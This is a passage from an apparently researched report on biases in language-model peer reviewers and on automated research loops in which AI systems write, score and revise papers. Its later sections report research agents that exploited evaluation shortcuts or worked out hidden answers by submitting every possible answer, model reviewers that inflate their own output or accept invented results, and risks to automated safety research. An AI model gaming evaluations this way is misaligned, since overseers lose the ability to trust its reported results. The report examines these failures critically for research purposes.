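To illustrate the effect on accuracy, suppose a judge makes 40 unjustified choices of its own summary, 60 justified ones, and 50 correct choices of the other summary. It is right in 110 of 150 cases. With authorship hidden, the averaged vector would reduce the number of correct choices to about 85, and the optimized vector would reduce it to about 96. Fine-tuning would raise it to about 119, while reversing only half the unjustified choices. That figure may be too favorable, because the researchers trained the judge on all their examples of each kind.

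The label "unjustified" is also doubtful. When Barzdukas and colleagues had people check the verdicts, they agreed with the three models in 80.2% of cases overall, but in only 43.8% of the cases labeled unjustified. In most of the cases with that label, people sided with the judge that the method was supposed to correct.

Steering also requires access to a model's internal activations, so organizers could use it only with an open model or with the developer's help. The experiment covered one small model and very short texts. Steering is a promising way to study self-preference, but it is not yet a usable remedy for peer review.

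### Telling the model to be fair

An instruction such as "ignore the authors' affiliation" costs nothing, but there is little evidence that it works. Barzdukas and colleagues warned their model judge that models tend to prefer their own output and told it to be aware of its bias, but this reversed none of its unjustified choices. According to Howell and colleagues, two 2025 studies of bias in high-stakes decisions, by Karvonen and Marks and by Nguyen and Tan, found that fairness instructions often had only superficial effects and that bias persisted across different prompts.

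None of these tests included an instruction about affiliation in a research paper review, so such an instruction might still help a little. But QwQ sometimes favored a famous university even after writing that affiliation shouldn't matter, which is some reason for doubt. Instructions may create a bias more easily than they remove one, since GPT-5.5 began to favor native English when researchers told it to give weight to style. Deleting the affiliation takes just as little effort and is much more reliable.

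Changing the procedure works better than asking the model to be fair. Yang, Hu and colleagues cut self-preference by nearly a third with a quality-by-quality comparison, though they didn't test it on paper reviews.

### Scoring presentation and soundness separately

Many conferences already ask for separate presentation and soundness scores. This helps with fluency bias because fluency mainly raised the clarity score in the experiment on native and non-native English. Organizers can therefore reduce its effect by giving that score less weight.

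Separate marks don't protect against every effect of style, since confident wording and tuned abstracts raised soundness marks too. If a model treats confident wording as a sign of rigor, it will still give confidently worded papers higher marks for soundness.

If a model fills in each field of the form after reading its earlier answers, a good impression of the prose may also carry over to its judgment of the science. Scoring soundness in a new session would prevent that, but the model would have to read the paper again. Comparing the two procedures on papers with planted faults would show whether using a new session also makes soundness scores more accurate.

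### Leaving the final score to people

Howell and colleagues want people to keep the final decision because people can weigh conflicting reviews and be accountable for the result. Human judgment also limits the effect of any bias that all models share, which a panel of models cannot remove.

Human control adds little if the reviewer sees the model's score first and only adjusts it slightly. AAAI plans to avoid this by withholding the AI review until reviewers have submitted their own. But people are biased too. They reacted far more strongly than models to a Nobel laureate's name, so blind review is at least as necessary for them.

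The main drawback is the human labor required. A conference that wants a careful human score in every review saves little time by using models. Organizers could save more by having people rescore only papers near the acceptance threshold, because a bias of 0.2 points can't change the decision on a paper a full point away. They would have to rescore papers on both sides of the threshold, since bias can lower scores as well as raise them. The range would also have to be wide enough to include papers with tuned abstracts, whose scores can rise by more than a point.

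### Auditing with counterfactual pairs

None of these remedies can be trusted without testing, because models differ and developers keep replacing them. Organizers can test a language-model reviewer with counterfactual pairs before each conference.

Such an audit is fairly cheap. If repeated scores of a paper have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as they do for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference between the scores of two versions has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Detecting a bias of 0.1 points with 80% probability then takes about 390 papers, or 780 reviews. At AAAI's cost of less than a dollar per review, testing each feature would cost under $800. Where the provider reveals probabilities, the audit can also use soft ratings, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did.

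Self-preference is harder to audit because the test requires an independent measure of quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers. They estimate that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Using the models' scores as the measure of quality would hide any preference that both models share with the reviewer.

An audit finds only the biases it tests for. It should also include papers with deliberately planted faults, to catch reviewers that ignore the manuscript. Authors deserve to know how a reviewer behaves, but if the published results show that it rewards confident prose, authors can use that knowledge to raise their scores.

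### Which remedy fits which bias

| Bias | Most useful remedy | Cost or weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous affiliations and authors | Delete names, affiliations and identifying links | Almost free, but the model may still recognize the work | Strong for visible names; human trials support it, but nobody has measured the effect of recognition |
| Labels naming the model that wrote the text | Delete the labels and review in a new session | Almost free | Moderate, from tasks other than paper review |
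| Self-preference based on style | Use another developer's model; small word changes may help | Paraphrasing can change the meaning, and fuller disguise backfired | Moderate for short answers, none for whole papers |
| Family preference | Exclude related reviewers and adjust for strictness | Requires knowing which model wrote the paper | Sound in principle, untested on papers |
| Preference for machine prose that all models share | Human scores | Expensive, and people have biases of their own | Indirect |
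| Fluent English | Separate presentation and soundness scores | Little | Moderate, from one experiment with six models |
| Confident wording | Human scores for soundness | Expensive | Weak; separate scores did not solve the problem |
| Wording tuned to a model | Several different models, with paraphrasing as a possible addition | Authors can adapt, and paraphrasing can introduce errors | Partial success in one study |

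## What happens when AI systems both write and review research?

An automated research system drafts papers, has a model score them, and uses the scores to choose which drafts to keep, revise or submit. Developers can also use the scores to train the next writing model. If the reviewing model overrates confident prose, the system will produce more of it, and later papers will fit the reviewing model's bias more closely than earlier ones did.

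AI systems already write and review research in loops. *LLM-REVal* simulated one in which a model revised and resubmitted rejected papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that use an automatic reviewer to decide whether to keep a result. It also describes CycleResearcher, a model that learned to write papers by earning high scores from a companion model, CycleReviewer. According to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), CycleReviewer's developers had trained it to imitate human scores, so CycleResearcher could learn to produce any feature that CycleReviewer wrongly associated with good papers.

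Developers also use model judges to support claims of progress. *PaperClaw* (2026) ranks a new paper-writing system above its rivals because Claude gave the system's example papers the highest overall score. The papers came from the systems' public pages and covered different topics, so the ranking depends on which examples each developer chose to show as well as on the judge.

### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

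*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes The AI Scientist, a system that does machine-learning research from idea to manuscript. Researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities built it. Models evaluate the work at nearly every stage. The system rates its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then tries many versions of an experiment, and a model picks the most promising one to develop further. Finally, the Automated Reviewer scores the manuscript. It has OpenAI's o4-mini write five separate reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, then act as area chair and combine them into one decision.

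The researchers compared those decisions with ICLR's own, using 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a separate set from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training. For a human baseline, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing would give about 50%.

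| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |

The study concludes that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people, though it acknowledges that the two conferences had different papers. But the Automated Reviewer accepts more bad papers, while people reject more good ones, and this difference matters if the reviewer has to filter many weak drafts. If only 10 of 100 drafts deserved acceptance, the Automated Reviewer would pass about 8 good drafts and 47 bad ones at the 2025 error rates, so 15% of the drafts it passed would be good. The human committee would pass about 5 good drafts and 15 bad ones, or 24% good.

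The researchers also used the reviewer to measure progress. Papers scored higher when newer models produced them and when the system ran more experiments per paper. The researchers took this as a strong sign that future versions will be much more capable. The research probably improved, but newer models may also write prose that o4-mini scores higher.

A small test with human reviewers gives some support to the Automated Reviewer's scores. The researchers submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. Reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written, but not which ones. One paper averaged 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The Automated Reviewer had also placed the system's recent papers close to the borderline for a workshop. However, people had chosen the three papers from a larger set of outputs, and the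 researchers judged none of them good enough for the main conference.

### A conference with AI authors and reviewers

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed 253 complete submissions on a six-point scale. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organizers then considered both the AI and human reviews and accepted 48 papers.

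Gemini matched the experts much less closely than GPT-5 or Claude did. On the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini used the words "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless" for the paper whose human reviewer, quoted earlier, suspected cherry-picked results. Gemini also gave the highest scores overall, which probably helped some weak papers reach the second stage.

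No expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so the conference's results don't show how many good ones the models filtered out. The agreement figures also cover only papers that passed the models' screening.

The AI reviews were useful in other ways. They caught one paper whose abstract and text named different genes as its main result, and another that gave two values for the same statistic. A separate program searched the web for every cited reference and found at least one suspect reference in 56% of submissions. That search could catch an invented citation no matter how convincing the paper was.

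The Agents4Science selection process also didn't favor papers with the least human involvement. Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Because human experts took part in the final choice, these figures don't show what the models would have chosen alone. Agents4Science had no revision stage, so it tested selection by model scores but not what happens when authors revise in response to them.

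### How a small bias grows

As a toy calculation, suppose that human-written and machine-written papers are equally good, and that a model's scores for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A conference accepts every paper that scores at least one point above the mean, or 15.9% of each group. If the model then adds 0.28 points to machine-written papers, the size of the gap in *LLM-REVal*, those papers can reach the same cutoff with an original score only 0.72 points above the mean. The conference now accepts 23.6% of them, nearly one and a half times the rate for human-written papers.

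A real conference has limited places. If half the submissions are machine-written and the conference still accepts 15.9% overall, its threshold has to rise to about 1.15 points above the original mean. The conference would then accept 19.2% of the machine-written papers and 12.5% of the human ones. Machine-written papers would make up 61% of the program, so a developer who trained the next model on accepted papers would be using mostly machine-written ones.

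Choosing among drafts creates a different problem. In a second toy calculation, a system writes 16 drafts of a paper, and a reviewer scores each one by adding its quality to its style. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently of style, which has variance v. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. For the draft with the highest score:

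expected gain in quality = 1.77 / √(1 + v)

| Variance of style | Expected gain in score | Expected gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 (same as quality) | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 (four times as large) | 3.95 | 0.79 |

As style varies more, the winning score rises but the gain in quality shrinks. The system could compensate by writing many more drafts. To raise quality by the full 1.77 standard deviations, it would need about 100 drafts if style varied as much as quality, and about 15,000 if style had four times the variance of quality.

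Quality still improves in every row. It would fall if the features that raise scores usually came with worse research, as they might when invented results look cleaner than real ones. With a style variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.6 between style and quality, the highest-scoring draft would be 0.22 standard deviations worse than an average one.

Random noise in the scores would do the same damage as style in this calculation, though averaging several reviews would reduce the noise. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) uses the term "proxy-quality gap" for the difference between the score a system optimizes and the true quality of its work, and argues that deeper searches find more work that scores well without being good.

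### Models that revise their own work

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured self-bias in models that criticize and revise their own output. They defined self-bias as the model's score for its answer minus the answer's true quality, which they usually estimated with software. Each model produced an answer, then wrote feedback on it and revised it for up to ten rounds, keeping a revision only if its own score for the answer rose.

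A graduate student also rated 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each of three models, before and after the ten rounds, on a 25-point scale.

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's ratings showed no measurable improvement in the translations, although an automatic measure found that they had become more fluent and easier to understand. GPT-4 and Gemini were increasingly crediting their own translations with improvements that hadn't happened.

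Some of this growth would have occurred even without a preference for the model's own text, because a model that keeps only the revisions it scores higher keeps many that it overrated by chance. In another test in the study, a real version of the toy calculation with 16 drafts, Llama 2 7B picked the best of several translations it had written. Its self-bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.7 with 16 and 20.9 with 32, and some of that rise would also have occurred without such a preference.

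A paraphrasing test gives better evidence that style matters. Xu and colleagues had three models reword 100 translations by another system without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the translations before the rewording. Afterward, all three models rated them more generously relative to their measured quality, even though the rewording mostly lowered that quality. The test involved no selection, so lucky scores can't explain the result.

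Self-revision sometimes helped. In one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write a text that used about 30 given words, and checking for a missing word is much easier than judging a translation. The share of texts containing all the words rose from around 2% to 20% by the fifth round.

Outside feedback worked better than self-feedback. The researchers gave three models comments from a program that had access to a correct translation. The comments gave the location and severity of each error but not how to fix it. The models' translations improved, and the bias was smaller. A reviewer of new research has no correct answer to compare against, though, so this result shows the value of outside information more than that of a second model.

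Larger models may also be less prone to the effect. Llama 2 70B's self-bias leveled off after the fifth round, while two smaller versions became steadily more biased. But Xu and colleagues did not separate self-preference from ordinary poor judgment. When Roytburg and colleagues separated the two in the experiments described earlier, larger models made fewer mistakes but favored their own wrong answers more.

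### Preferences that pass through training data

A separate reviewer model may still be biased toward the writing model's work if the writing model learned from that reviewer or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against each other.

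The leakage score measures how much higher a copy's win rate is under the judge that taught it than its average under both judges. When the copies taught by GPT-4o and Gemini competed, the score was 23.6%. If each copy won half the time on average, that score would mean it won about 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other judge. Both judges compared the same answers, so a difference in answer quality can't explain the gap.

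The pair of Llama and Gemini also favored their own copies, with a score of 16.4%, but the pair of GPT-4o and Llama did not (−0.1%). This may be because Gemini has the strongest bias or because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences. The score would not detect a preference that both judges share, even if people disagreed with it.

The strength of the effect depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training data.

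| Relationship between judge and data-writing model | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data-writing model had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series | 2.8% |

The 23.6% came from training the small model to imitate a large model's answers. When the researchers instead trained it on the large models' choices between pairs of answers, the score was only 5.2%. The second method is closer to training a writing model on a reviewer's scores, so the larger figure may exaggerate the danger of doing that. But this was a single round of training, and a system that trained against the same reviewer repeatedly might adapt to it more.

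The judges could not reliably recognize answers from models trained to imitate them, so recognition probably didn't cause the preference. The answers did carry traces of the imitated model, which a small classifier identified correctly 82.4% of the time. In a later version of the test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the preference score for the GPT-4o and Gemini imitators from 17.5% to 9.0%. The preference was weakest for mathematics and stronger for questions with no single right answer.

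Judged against human verdicts, GPT-4 also wrongly favored models trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce that error, but adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples cut it from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Li and colleagues therefore offer conflicting evidence on whether changing an answer's style is a practical remedy.

In practice, it is hard for an automated research system to find an independent reviewer, because developers rarely disclose what they trained their models on, and a model may have learned from another developer's output. Even a small share of such data produced some leakage, and larger shares produced more.

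### When reviews improve the research

The loop can also lead to changes in the research itself, as peer review is supposed to. The laundering systems described earlier changed only the text, but the system in *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) edited code, added baselines and ran new experiments to revise 25 rejected and 5 borderline ICLR papers. Human reviews guided the first revision, and an AI reviewer guided four more. The AI reviewer saw only the current manuscript, not earlier drafts or scores.

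The reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. Scores from Stanford Reviewer, an outside AI system that had no part in the revisions, also rose, from 5.50 to 6.15. That increase was more than half as large as the one from the reviewer the revisions were aimed at.

Each reviewer's figure uses the version it scored highest, which exaggerates both gains. If repeated scores of an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest of five would be about 0.58 points above the average, which is nearly all of Stanford Reviewer's 0.65-point gain. But both reviewers' average scores rose over successive rounds, which chance alone would not explain. A system that received the same general instruction each round, instead of new reviews, improved much less.

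In its revisions, the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. This is the best evidence that the reviewer was judging substance, because a reviewer that responded mainly to polish should have dropped more of its complaints about novelty as the papers became more polished. Those complaints also seem to have been fair. Vats and colleagues checked the 14 that cited specific earlier work and found that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objection.

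It is unclear how much the finished papers improved, because there is no comparison with human scores and two AI reviewers may share preferences. Still, new experiments justify a higher score better than changes in wording do. Better models should make this cycle of review and revision more useful, since they find more errors and can run more of the experiments that a review requests.

### What authors and reviewers learn to do

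Even a reviewer that improves individual papers can change which research people and systems choose to do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, analyze this with a mathematical model. Authors choose between work designed for acceptance and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful checking and relying on quick signs of merit. If x is the share of authors aiming for acceptance and y is the share of quick reviews, then:

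authors' advantage from aiming for acceptance = α + βy

reviewers' advantage from reviewing quickly = γ + κx

Suppose researchers benefit more from exploratory work when all reviews are careful, but more from work designed for acceptance once over 40% of reviews are quick. Reviewers face a similar threshold if a large number of acceptance-oriented papers makes careful checking take too much effort. The community can then settle into either exploratory work with careful reviews or acceptance-oriented work with quick ones, and nobody gains by changing alone. A temporary program of audits, or of rewards for careful reviewing, could have a lasting effect if it moved the community past the threshold.

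This model uses illustrative numbers, so it shows how a trap could form, not whether research is in one. Liu and colleagues cite some evidence for its assumptions. In a 2026 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, model reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that reported invented experiments, and some gave a passing score after raising concerns about integrity. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, people were more likely to select proposals that human raters considered novel, but GPT-4o was not. Baumann and colleagues found that rewritten papers were slightly more similar to one another, which would also fit a narrowing of research, although the similarity was in the writing.

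### Where something other than a model decides

A proof checker limits the loop of AI systems reviewing AI-written research because its result does not depend on prose. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day later, the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI had posted on October 6 came with proof code of this kind.

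For judging correctness, a formal proof checker corresponds to the toy calculation with no variation in style. A system can try thousands of proofs and keep any that pass, because searching harder doesn't make a false proof more likely to get through. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, and a model that ranks theorems by importance could still be biased.

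Experiments can have outside checks too, though weaker ones. *Scientist World* (2026) scores AI research agents on data they never see while developing a method. Their gains usually carried over to this hidden data, and only 5% to 8% of runs improved during development but got worse on the hidden data. This check misses shortcuts that work on both sets of data. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* describes agents that found such shortcuts, and others that worked out hidden answers by submitting each possible answer and comparing the scores.

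Giving reviewers a project's code and records also helps. Liu and colleagues cite an audit by Luo and colleagues in which a checker classified papers correctly 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone and 81.5% of the time with the project's files. Invented results are much harder to defend when the reviewer can check whether a run produced them.

Some problems in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, have measurable answers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Each method was scored by how much of the performance gap between the two models it closed. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. Claude agents reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Persuasive writing wouldn't have helped the agents, because they had to raise a measured score. But according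 to The Decoder, the gains vanished in production, so even measured results can fail to hold up in practical use.

Anthropic's researchers say that giving well-specified problems to agents frees people to work on vaguer ones that need more human judgment. The company has since had Claude work on benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy. The resulting paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that these tests only approximate how a model behaves in use and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

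Much of alignment research depends on human judgment, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does, so they have to test it in other ways and judge what the results imply. People often get these judgments wrong, so training agents to win human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

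Using several model reviewers helps less when they share errors. Suppose three of them each miss a fatal flaw in a safety argument 10% of the time. All three will miss it in one case in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if they always make the same errors. In the second situation, a team that assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen but don't measure how often, and human researchers share blind spots too. But a loop that selects for favorable reviews would be especially risky in safety research, particularly if reviewers also mark down papers that warn of danger, as *LLM-REVal* tentatively suggests. In most fields, later experiments eventually expose mistakes that reviewers missed. A mistaken safety assessment may come to light only when a system that people deployed because of it causes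 harm.
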